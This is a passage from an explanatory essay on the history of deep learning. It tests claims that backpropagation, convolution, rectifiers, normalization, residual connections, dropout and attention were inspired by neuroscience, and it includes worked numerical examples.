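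An engineer steering a rocket faces the same calculation, because each steering decision affects where the rocket ends up through all the steps that follow. Control theorists in the 1950s had the adjoint method, which works backwards from the final error to find how much each decision contributed. Henry Kelley applied it to flight paths in 1960, and Arthur Bryson applied it to processes with many stages in 1961. The method is very nearly backpropagation if layers replace time steps and weights replace steering decisions. *Backstory of Backpropagation*, an online history, argues that a slight generalization of the adjoint method would have been enough to produce backpropagation.

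Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about how rounding errors build up in long computations. He published a version in English in 1976, but neural network researchers took no notice. *Backstory of Backpropagation* credits him with describing the procedure first, but not with bringing it into neural networks.

Paul Werbos is the one inventor of backpropagation who claims a psychological source. He says he had the method by 1971, included it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, and could not get it published until about 1982. According to the National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography*, he wanted a biologically plausible way for a system to learn from rewards, and found it by turning Sigmund Freud's theory of "psychic energy" into an algorithm. *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (Werbos,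 1988) traced the method to numerical analysis and statistics, and *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets* (Werbos, 2006) described how many fields had developed it under different names. These accounts are compatible, since he could have taken the idea from Freud and the mathematics from elsewhere. But Freud's psychic energy was not a finding about neurons, so it would count as neuroscience only under a definition as broad as that of Hassabis and colleagues, which includes psychology.

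David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. They trained networks to recognise symmetrical patterns and to complete statements about family relationships, and found that the hidden units had come to represent useful features that nobody had specified, such as a person's generation. Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with first appreciating what the method meant for the study of intelligence. They may well be right, but recognising the method's importance is different from inventing it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that the procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

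Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, pressed this objection in *The Recent Excitement about Neural Networks* (1989). In the worked example, finding the slope for w₁ meant multiplying the error by w₂, the same weight that carried the signal forwards. A real axon carries spikes in only one direction. To do the same calculation, a brain would have to send precise errors back along its axons or maintain a second set of connections whose strengths matched the first, and Crick thought both very unlikely.

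The blog post *Brains and backprop* collects Hinton's replies to this and other objections. A neuron might signal a feature by its level of activity and an error by how fast that activity is changing. Spikes could serve as noisy samples of a continuous quantity. The hardest objection was the lack of matching feedback connections, which led Hinton to give up on the idea for about a decade. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues reported that networks can learn when the error travels back through fixed, random weights. During training, the forward weights adjust until the random feedback becomes useful.

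That result held for fairly small tasks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton and Lillicrap, tried random feedback and other biologically motivated methods on ImageNet and found them much worse than backpropagation. *Backpropagation and the Brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) therefore made a weaker claim. It proposed that feedback connections nudge neurons towards better activity, and that each synapse uses the difference between the activity before and after the nudge as a local stand-in for the error. The brain would then approximate the result of backpropagation without carrying out its steps. A commenter on *Brains and backprop* makes the related point that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate slopes, and a system might follow slopes it estimates by other means.

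Experimenters have begun to look for such signals. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, observed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. On the dendrites near the cell body, synapses grew stronger when their activity coincided with the cell's own spikes, roughly as Hebb proposed. On the dendrites that reach towards the surface of the cortex, strengthening was associated with activity in neighbouring synapses, and it continued when the researchers suppressed the cell's spikes. One neuron can therefore follow different learning rules in different places. Several proposed brain versions of backpropagation need this kind of separation, but the experiment did not show that either rule depends on an error.

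Mark Harnett's lab at MIT came closer, in work first posted as a preprint in 2023. To rotate a pattern on a screen, mice had to raise the activity of one small group of neurons and lower that of another. Signals in the neurons' outer dendrites had opposite signs in the two groups, in line with what each neuron had to do, and disrupting these signals with light impaired learning. A reward signal broadcast equally to all cells would not differ between the groups. Backpropagation requires an individual instruction for each neuron, but so do rival methods. These neurons also controlled the screen directly, so the experiment did not test whether the brain can pass an error back through several layers.

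On the tests set out earlier, backpropagation is the clearest case against the brain account. Its main inventors were working on flight paths, rounding errors and statistics, several people developed it independently, and no finding about the brain preceded it. Versions closer to biology have performed worse at scale. If the brain does estimate the same gradients, that would be convergence rather than evidence that backpropagation came from neuroscience.

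### Convolution

Convolution has the best-documented link to a specific discovery in neuroscience. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle and position. Complex cells also responded to a particular angle, but continued to respond when the bar or edge shifted position. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

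Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK who also made early use of rectifiers, built this scheme into a network. His 1980 neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which detect features, with layers of C-cells, which respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells does. He explicitly compared this structure with Hubel and Wiesel's model. The neocognitron learned without labels or backpropagation and could recognise simple characters even when they were shifted or slightly distorted.

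A row of five pixels is enough to explain the three ingredients. The pixels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, with an edge between the second and third. Each unit takes a neighbouring pair and subtracts the left pixel from the right one. The four outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0, and the 1 marks the edge.

With *local receptive fields*, each unit takes input from only a small part of the image, here two pixels. With *weight sharing*, all four units use the same weights, −1 and 1, so an edge produces the same response wherever it is. *Pooling* merges neighbouring responses, here by taking the larger output of each successive pair, so 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 1, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the outputs become 1, 0, 0, 0, but the pooled result is still 1, 0.

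Pooling has a clear biological source in the complex cell. Hassabis and colleagues say that recordings from visual cortex directly inspired several operations of modern convolutional networks, including max pooling. Fukushima's C-cells support the general claim. But the 1989 digit reader had no separate pooling layers and instead skipped every other position, so pooling was not essential to the first practical success.

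Local receptive fields also came from biology, though not from Hubel and Wiesel alone. Rosenblatt's fuller design of 1958 had a layer in which each unit drew most of its inputs from around one point on the retina, and he cited physiological evidence for this arrangement. In *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Kuzovkin (2020) repeats a claim that Hubel and Wiesel's papers of 1959 and 1962 inspired the layered perceptron. This is doubtful because Rosenblatt's 1958 design already had several layers. It is safer to say that Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired the alternation of detecting and merging that Fukushima adopted.

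Weight sharing is hard to attribute to the brain, because synapses in different parts of the cortex are physically separate and no known mechanism copies a change in one to all its counterparts. Fukushima designed his network so that the cell with the strongest response in each sheet of S-cells learned, and the rest of the sheet took on the same weights. Yann LeCun and colleagues, who built a network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The first hidden layer of LeCun's network had 768 units, each connected to a window of 25 pixels. Sharing weights in twelve sets reduced the number to learn in that layer from 19,200 to 300, not counting biases. Trained with backpropagation, the network misread about 5% of the test digits.

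In *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), LeCun also measured how much local fields and weight sharing each improved accuracy, using a set of 480 digits. A network whose hidden units were each connected to the whole image classified 87% of the 160 test digits correctly. Restricting the units to local fields raised this to 88.5%, a difference of two or three digits. Sharing weights in one layer raised it to 94%, and sharing them in two layers raised it to 98.4%. The test set was tiny and the networks differed in other ways too, but most of the improvement came with weight sharing, which has no known counterpart in the brain.

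A defender of the brain account could answer that the brain may achieve something like weight sharing without copying weights. Edges at every angle appear in every part of the visual field, so separate cells with the same learning rule could end up with similar weights. In 2021, Roman Pogodin and colleagues got a version of this idea to work by adding connections that let neighbouring units align their weights. Their result shows that a brain could work this way, but it is not known whether any brain does.

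Engineers also had a reason to share weights that needed no evidence from the visual cortex. The signal predictor in Widrow and Hoff's report applies one set of weights to each successive stretch of a signal, which is already a convolution over time. Alex Waibel and colleagues did the same inside a neural network for speech. Their time-delay network had to distinguish the sounds "b", "d" and "g" without being given the exact time each began. A "b" is still a "b" if it arrives slightly later, so the network applied the same weights at every moment. It recognised 98.5% of the test sounds, compared with 93.7% for the standard statistical method.

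*Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (Aimone, 2017) dates the biological knowledge used in convolution to the 1950s and 1960s and notes that neuroscientists have since learned a great deal that machine learning has not taken up.

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that image recognition could work without most of the structure of convolutional networks. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer onwards. Trained on about 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but after training on 300 million it did better, which fits the pattern Sutton describes. Convolutional networks remained competitive, however, when Zhuang Liu and colleagues updated their design in 2022. The vision transformer has no local fields beyond the initial patches and no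 stages of pooling, but it still applies the same learned weights to every patch. Of the three ingredients, engineers kept weight sharing most fully, and they did not get it from the brain.

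## Where the methods for training deep networks came from

By 1990 researchers had artificial neurons, backpropagation and convolution, but outside convolutional networks they could rarely train networks with more than two or three hidden layers. Rectifiers, normalization and residual connections changed that between about 2009 and 2015, and dropout made it easier to train large networks on limited data. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell counts all of these except dropout as cases in which deep learning mirrors the brain. He names a source for each, so his claims are fairly easy to check.

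### Shrinking gradients

The older activation functions weaken a signal at every layer. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is steepest where its input z is 0, and even there its slope is only 0.25. In a chain of twenty sigmoid units, each with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, a first input of 0.5 makes every weighted sum 0 and every output 0.5. Raising that input by 0.1 raises the first unit's output by about 0.025, the second's by 0.006, the fifth's by 0.0001 and the twentieth's by about 10⁻¹³.

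Backpropagation multiplies the same slopes in the opposite direction. In this chain, the slope for the first weight is about 275 billion times smaller than for the last one, so gradient descent hardly changes the early layers.

Larger weights do not reliably solve the problem. A weight of 4 would cancel the factor of 0.25, but only while the sums stay near 0. At a sum of 2, the sigmoid's slope is 0.105, so each layer passes on 42% of the change, and after twenty layers about 3 parts in 100 million remain. With a weight of 8 and sums near 0, each layer doubles the change, and twenty layers multiply it by about a million.

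Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his diploma thesis in Munich in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues did so independently in 1994. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton's group got around it with pre-training. They trained each layer separately on unlabelled data, so that the early layers already detected something useful before backpropagation started. Other researchers calculated how large the random starting weights should be to keep signals at a steady size. Pre-training soon lost much of its importance, mainly because of a different activation function.

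### Rectifiers

The rectifier, f(x) = max(0, x), has a slope of 1 for every positive input. Twenty rectifiers in a row, with weights of 1 and no biases, would pass on all of the 0.1. With weights of 0.8, only about 1% of it would arrive. The starting weights therefore still matter, but the activation function no longer weakens the signal.

Cannell calls rectifiers "directly neuro inspired", citing a paper from 2011. Fukushima had already used them in a 1969 model of early vision, which supports Cannell's view. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett, Yann LeCun and colleagues tried several rectifying functions in convolutional networks and found that rectification, together with a form of normalization, mattered more for recognising objects than anything else they varied.

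A year later, Nair and Hinton (2010) derived the rectifier from statistics in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. They started from a unit that is either on or off, and turns on with a probability given by the sigmoid. To let it convey more information, they replaced it with an infinite number of copies that share the same weights but are progressively harder to turn on. For a total input of 2, the copies turn on with probabilities of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38, 0.18 and so on, which add up to about 2.12. The sum is always very close to log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve called softplus, which gives 2.13 for an input of 2. Calculating so many sigmoids is slow, so Nair and Hinton replaced the whole set with a rectifier plus some random noise. Without the noise, the rectifier outputs 2 for the same input.

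They tested this on pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds. With one hidden layer and no pre-training, a network of rectifiers misclassified 17.8% of the test pictures, and a network of on-off units misclassified 23.0%. Pre-training lowered the errors to 16.5% and 18.7%, so the rectifiers did better without pre-training than the on-off units did with it.

The derivation uses no facts about neurons, but Nair and Hinton remark that their modified units are more useful in practice and "far more interesting as models of real neurons". This may be a sign that biology helped guide them, or a welcome side effect of a statistical argument.

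Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, the paper Cannell cites, give biology a much larger role. They start from a standard model of the neuron, in which the firing rate is zero until the input current passes a threshold and then rises. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve then popular with engineers, instead gives a strongly negative output for a strongly negative input. They also cite estimates that only 1–4% of the brain's neurons are active at once, which saves energy. About half of the rectifiers in a new network output exactly zero, whereas sigmoid units with small starting weights are all half active.

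The same paper gives engineering reasons too. Gradients pass undiminished through the active units, and a computer does not have to calculate an exponential. Glorot and colleagues compared three activation functions in networks with two or three hidden layers. Without pre-training, the test errors were:

| Activation function | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Distorted characters | Toys |
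|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Softplus | 1.77% | 53.20% | 35.48% | 17.68% |
| Tanh | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |

The rectifier did best on all four tasks. Tanh beat softplus on the digits and the photographs, even though softplus, like the rectifier, never goes negative. This suggests that the rectifier's likeness to a neuron was not the reason for its success. The networks also did not need activity as sparse as the brain's. On the digits, accuracy held up until around 85% of the units were inactive, compared with an estimated 96–99% in the brain.

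One step in the experiment has both a biological and an engineering explanation. To keep the average activity near zero, Glorot and colleagues multiplied the output of half the units by −1. They note that one can think of these units as inhibitory neurons or of the sign change as simply a numerical adjustment.

Pre-training did not improve their rectifier networks' results on the images of characters or toys. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues, written in 2011 but posted in 2016) also cites results in which pre-training adds little once a network has suitable activation functions.

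The network that won the ImageNet contest made rectifiers standard. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a four-layer convolutional network on small photographs, once with rectifiers and once with tanh, tuning the learning rate for each version to make training as fast as possible. The version with rectifiers reached a training error of 25% six times faster. Krizhevsky and his colleagues chose rectifiers for this speed, crediting Nair and Hinton, and said they could not have experimented with networks as large as the contest winner using the older functions.

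Speech researchers found similar benefits. In *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (2013), Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues replaced sigmoids with rectifiers, which made networks faster and simpler to train and improved their results on new recordings. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (2013), Maas, Hannun and Ng lowered the share of wrongly recognised words by two percentage points without any pre-training. They also tried a "leaky" rectifier, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. It worked about as well, although its negative outputs could not represent a neuron's firing rate.

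Other variants moved further from the neuron. Fleuret teaches two of them in *Deep learning / 6.2. Rectifiers*. The exponential linear unit of 2015 has an output that levels off at a negative value, and a unit of 2016 returns two numbers, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). In 2017, researchers at Google found Swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), through an automated search of many formulas. Its output is −0.07 for an input of −4 and −0.27 for an input of −1, so it falls and then rises again as the input increases.

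Many current language models, including Meta's Llama series, combine Swish with a gate. Each of these layers computes two sets of weighted sums from the same input x, applies Swish to one set, and multiplies the two sets together number by number:

Swish(xW) × xV

Noam Shazeer of Google tested the gated linear unit and several similar formulas in 2020 and found that they improved language models without making them larger. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

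Glorot and colleagues' paper is good evidence that neuroscience inspired the rectifier, and neuroscientists had described the firing curve long before. The brain account does less well on the other tests. Nair and Hinton reached the same function through statistics, Jarrett and colleagues reached it through experiment, and versions that no neuron could implement performed as well or better. Gradients pass easily through all the successful versions. Cannell is right that neuroscience played a part, but "directly" suggests a single route, and there were at least three.

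### Normalization

Normalization rescales a unit's activity by comparing it with other activity. Its two best-known early forms in deep learning had very different origins.

Krizhevsky and colleagues used local response normalization, which they described as a form of lateral inhibition inspired by real neurons. In lateral inhibition, active neurons suppress their neighbours. Where a is the activity of a unit, the formula is

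b = a / (k + α·Σa²)^β

The sum covers the unit and a few others that look at the same place in the image but detect different features, and k, α and β are constants. If the other units are very active, b becomes smaller. The likeness to the brain was loose, since the feature detectors were numbered arbitrarily before training and "neighbours" were those with adjacent numbers. The method lowered the error on ImageNet by one to two percentage points.

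Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford tried local response normalization in one of their VGG networks, which were deeper but otherwise simple. The error was 29.7% with it and 29.6% without it. Because it also took up memory and computing time, they left it out of their other networks, and most designers soon did the same.

Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, compares a unit with itself. It takes the unit's values for all the examples in a mini-batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

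y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here σ² is the variance, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and training adjusts γ and β. Suppose a unit's values for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the results are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With this method, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of an existing image network in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

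Batch normalization was developed for statistical reasons. While a network trains, each layer's inputs keep changing because the layers before it are also learning, and Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to reduce this "internal covariate shift". They knew of methods that normalize within a single image, including one that Siwei Lyu and Eero Simoncelli had based on models of vision. They preferred another approach because, they argued, such methods discard information about the overall strength of a signal.

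The original explanation for batch normalization, that it reduces shifts in the inputs to each layer during training, has not held up well. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added random noise after batch normalization, with a mean and size that changed at every step, so that each layer's inputs shifted more than in an ordinary network. The network still trained almost as well as with batch normalization alone, and much better than one without it. They concluded that the method helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. Other theorists emphasise that it separates the length of a vector of weights from its direction. Designers adopted batch normalization because it worked, before anyone could satisfactorily explain why.

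Cannell argues that normalization was already a well-known feature of brain circuits. He cites a 2012 review in which the neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call it a "canonical" neural computation, one that brains use repeatedly. In their model, a neuron's response is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the pooled input of many neurons. Heeger had developed the model around 1992 to explain why the responses of cells in the visual cortex level off as contrast rises. By 2012 researchers had fitted versions of it to the retina, the fruit fly's sense of smell and the effects of attention.

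The brain finding came more than twenty years before batch normalization, but batch normalization requires a unit's responses to many images at once, and a brain sees one scene at a time. The successors of batch normalization are closer to Carandini and Heeger's model. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton proposed layer normalization, which was then used in transformers. It takes the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single example, so it does not depend on the mini-batch. In 2019 Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich dropped the subtraction of the mean to save time, and many language models now use their version. It divides each unit's activity by the root mean square of the layer's activities, which is very nearly the brain model's division by pooled activity. For example, if a layer has four units with activities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the root mean square is about 5.48, and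 dividing by it gives 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46.

Designers seem to have converged on the neuroscientists' formula for the brain while trying to save computation. Mengye Ren and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that batch and layer normalization can be written as variants of that formula.

Experiments that remove normalization weaken this case. In 2021, Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind trained high-performing image networks without it, using scaled weights and a limit on gradient size. In 2025, Jiachen Zhu, Kaiming He, Yann LeCun and colleagues replaced every normalization layer in a range of transformers with the function tanh(αx), where α is a single number learned for each layer, followed by the usual learned scaling. The modified networks, which included language models with up to 70 billion weights, matched or beat the originals in most tests.

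With tanh(αx), each unit's output depends only on its own input, without the comparison with other neurons that defines normalization in the brain. Likeness to the brain explains very little if both normalization and its absence count as brain-like, as they would if tanh were taken to imitate neurons' maximum firing rate. Many open language models released in 2025 still used normalization, perhaps because it takes little compute and is well understood.

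### Residual connections

A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output:

y = x + F(x)

In y = x + F(x), F is the block, usually two or three ordinary layers, which only has to learn how x should change. The slope of y with respect to x is 1 plus the slope of F. If the slope of F is between −0.1 and 0.1 in each of twenty blocks, the product of the twenty slopes of y is between about 0.12 and 6.7, compared with about 10⁻¹² for the twenty sigmoids.

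A path with a slope of 1 was already the central idea of the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. A recurrent network that reads a sequence of 1,000 items passes its signals through the same layer 1,000 times, so its gradients can shrink even faster than those of a deep feedforward network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked what a unit connected to itself would have to do to keep the error constant. The answer was that it must add up its inputs without squashing them and feed its value back with a weight of exactly 1. The memory cell therefore follows the rule

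new value = old value + gate × new content

where the gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much enters. A second gate controls how much of the stored value the cell passes on. The cell could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. In 2000 Felix Gers and colleagues added a third gate, which multiplies the old value and lets the cell forget.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes its name from psychology, but its design came from an analysis of gradients. Wang and Raj credit it with solving the vanishing-gradient problem. In 2017, when the LSTM was already twenty years old, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues proposed that circuits in the cortex might work like an LSTM with modified gates.

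In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber applied the same idea to feedforward networks, and they named the LSTM as their inspiration. Each layer of their highway network mixes a transformed version of its input, H(x), with the input itself:

y = T·H(x) + (1 − T)·x

The gate T is again between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1, the output is one tenth transformed and nine tenths unchanged.

Seven months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, left out the gates. They call highway networks concurrent work and object that a closed gate can cut off the shortcut. Schmidhuber has insisted since then that a residual network is a highway network with its gates always open. The residual learning paper also lists other precedents, including methods for solving differential equations that work on the difference between a coarse solution and a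 fine one, but it cites no neuroscience papers.

Without residual connections, a convolutional network with 56 layers did worse on a set of small photographs than one with 20. Overfitting was not the cause, because the deeper network also made more errors on its training images. In principle, it could have done at least as well by copying the 20-layer network and using its other 36 layers to pass the signal on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution. Residual connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, F, so the layers can easily pass a signal on unchanged by making F zero. With these connections, the error on new images fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110.

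The comparison on ImageNet was especially clean because the shortcuts added no weights and hardly any computation:

| Depth | Error without shortcuts | Error with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Shrinking gradients probably did not cause the trouble in these experiments. All the networks used batch normalization, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients in the ordinary ones were a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not help. They guessed that very deep ordinary networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later research.

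Limits on memory and computing time influenced the details of the design. Shortcuts with their own weights gave slightly better results, but He and colleagues used them only where the sizes of two layers differed, to save memory and time. In their deepest networks, they reduced the number of channels before the most computationally demanding convolution to keep training time manageable. Their 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the largest VGG network, which had 19 layers.

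Cannell describes the residual network as functionally equivalent to repeated estimation in the cortex, where a circuit improves its interpretation of a scene over several cycles. He cites two papers from 2016. In April, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio of MIT showed that a residual network whose blocks all have the same weights is exactly equivalent to a small recurrent network that runs for many steps. They suggested that such recurrent networks could be a plausible model of the visual cortex. In December, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed that successive blocks refine one estimate instead of each computing something new.

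Some experimental evidence supports this interpretation. In 2016, Andreas Veit and colleagues found that deleting a single block from a trained residual network barely reduced its accuracy, whereas deleting a layer from a VGG network ruined it. One would expect this if each block makes a small correction. But the residual networks that won contests had different weights in every block, while a cortical circuit uses the same synapses in each cycle. When Liao and Poggio gave all the blocks the same weights, as the comparison with cortex requires, the network needed far fewer weights and had similar, but not clearly better, accuracy.

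Both of Cannell's papers appeared after residual networks had won the 2015 ImageNet contest, so the dates and citations suggest that the comparison with the cortex came after the method. The two could still have converged, if the cortex turns out to refine its estimates in the same way. Neuroscientists have long known that some fibres in the cortex skip stages of visual processing, but these fibres do not necessarily carry an unchanged copy that the next stage adds to its own result. Residual connections have lasted better than the other methods from these years, and transformers have used them since 2017.

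### Dropout

Dropout switches off a new random set of units, often half of a layer, for each training example. Each unit therefore has to learn to detect something useful without depending on particular other units to correct its errors. After training, all the units stay on, with their outgoing weights halved because twice as many are active. Hinton and four colleagues introduced the method in 2012. On a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits, it reduced the errors of an ordinary network from about 160 to 130, and to 110 when they also blanked out a fifth of the pixels during training. Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout in the largest layers of their ImageNet network to prevent overfitting.

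Hinton has given several accounts of where the idea for dropout came from. The 2012 paper explains dropout as a way to average the predictions of a huge number of different networks with little computation. Such averaging is well established in statistics. The paper then compares dropout with a theory about the role of sex in evolution, which holds that genes must be useful in many combinations because they are repeatedly mixed with new ones. In a 2014 online Q&A, Hinton said he had noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing and supposed that this made it harder for them to conspire in a fraud. He realised that removing random sets of neurons would prevent conspiracies among them too.

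Hassabis and colleagues instead write that the randomness of real neurons' firing motivated dropout, and cite the 2012 paper. Hinton did connect the two in a lecture that year called "Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning", but he argued mainly in the other direction, that the success of random signals in machine learning might explain why neurons fire so irregularly. Hinton has spent his career thinking about the brain and may well have had noisy neurons in mind, so one cannot rule out some influence. The documents better support statistics, evolutionary theory and the bank as sources of the idea.

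Researchers could also have arrived at dropout by an obvious route from mathematics. Christopher Bishop had shown in 1995 that adding a little noise to a network's inputs has nearly the same effect as a standard penalty on overly complicated solutions.

Dropout has since become less common. Kaiming He and colleagues left it out of their residual networks, following the practice with batch normalization. The 2017 transformer switched off a tenth of its units during training, but Google trained its large language model PaLM in 2022 without dropout, except when adapting the finished model to particular tasks. Such models see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it. In 2025, Houjun Liu and colleagues compared training with and without dropout on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and got better results without it. However, dropout helped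 considerably when Fuzhao Xue and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on the same text in 2023, so it may become useful again if developers run short of new text.

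## Where attention and the transformer came from

The 2017 transformer depends heavily on the residual connections, layer normalization, rectifiers and dropout just described. Its central operation, attention, was introduced in 2014 to fix a problem in a translation program.

### A sentence squeezed into one vector

In 2014 several groups were trying to translate with a pair of recurrent networks. One, the encoder, read the source sentence word by word, updating a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The other, the decoder, then wrote the translation from the final vector alone, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into as many numbers as a five-word one.

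Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length vector passed from the encoder network to the decoder network was a bottleneck. A pair of these networks that they trained to translate English into French did much worse on long sentences than on short ones. It translated the start of a sentence about doctors who admit patients to hospital well, but then translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that meant "based on his state of health".

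They solved this by keeping a separate vector for every source word. Before the decoder writes each word, a small network scores how relevant each source word is. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The decoder then receives the weighted average of the source vectors. Every step has a usable slope, so backpropagation can train the scoring network together with the rest, and nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one. When translating "European Economic Area", the network put most weight on "Area" as it wrote "zone", then moved back through "Economic" and "European".

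Bahdanau and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the old network scored 17.8 and the new one 26.8. The new network scored 21.5 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. Further training on the longer sentences raised the 26.8 to 28.5. An established system built from phrase tables scored 33.3, but the new network scored slightly higher than it on sentences without rare words. Each network trained on a single GPU, the best one for 252 hours.

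In an email that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in December 2024, Bahdanau described how he came to the idea. He had joined Bengio's laboratory in Montreal as an intern and doubted from the start that one vector could hold a sentence. He first imagined two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. Cho recognised this as equivalent to an existing model by Alex Graves, and it was too complicated to build in the five weeks Bahdanau had left. Moving the cursors in step was easier and more or less worked, but he found it inelegant. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He traces this partly to translation exercises at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. In the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho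 remembers Bahdanau arriving one morning with the idea and explaining it on paper.

Bahdanau's design, which he called RNNsearch, already worked before the word "attention" was applied to it. He says that Bengio added the word to the paper's conclusion in one of the last rounds of editing. But the paper uses it in the description of the decoder, and the conclusion still describes searching, so he may be misremembering where Bengio added it.

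The school exercises count as inspiration from human behaviour, but Bahdanau was drawing on his own experience. The paper cites no research on attention in people or animals, and he says the invention was independent of earlier work in cognitive science.

The brain account fits Graves's work better. In October 2014, he and two colleagues at DeepMind published the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads from a separate memory by taking a softmax-weighted average of its contents. Their paper discusses working memory in psychology and neuroscience at some length. Bahdanau regards this way of reading memory as the same idea as his attention mechanism, reached for different reasons. Researchers at Facebook published a similar method for memory lookup the same month.

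Statisticians had known the basic formula behind attention for fifty years. In 1964, Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed estimating an unknown value by averaging known ones, giving more weight to the cases most similar to the new one. Neural networks added a learned measure of similarity. Bahdanau thinks that someone else would soon have found attention without him, and that the idea came only once GPUs were fast enough to make people take deep learning seriously.

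### The calculation

The transformer's version of attention is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. Three sets of learned weights turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value the content it passes on. Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, and d is the number of entries in a key. In practice, training determines all these numbers, and they rarely have such a tidy interpretation. The ones below are made up, with d = 2:

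| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| chase | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| cats | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

To update "chase", the network multiplies its query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives scores of 2 for "Dogs", 0 for "chase" and 1 for "cats". Dividing by √2 gives 1.41, 0 and 0.71. The exponentials of these numbers are 4.11, 1 and 2.03, with a total of 7.14, so the weights are 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28. The new vector for "chase" is therefore

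0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1) = (0.86, 0.42)

The same steps for all three tokens give:

| Token | Weight on "Dogs" | Weight on "chase" | Weight on "cats" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.50, 0.75) |
| chase | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.86, 0.42) |
| cats | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.50) |

No row depends on another row's result, so a GPU can compute them all together as two matrix products with a softmax in between.

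A network that predicts the next word must not have access to it in advance. It therefore sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. With this mask, "chase" attends only to "Dogs" and itself, with weights of 0.80 and 0.20.

### Why Google dropped recurrence

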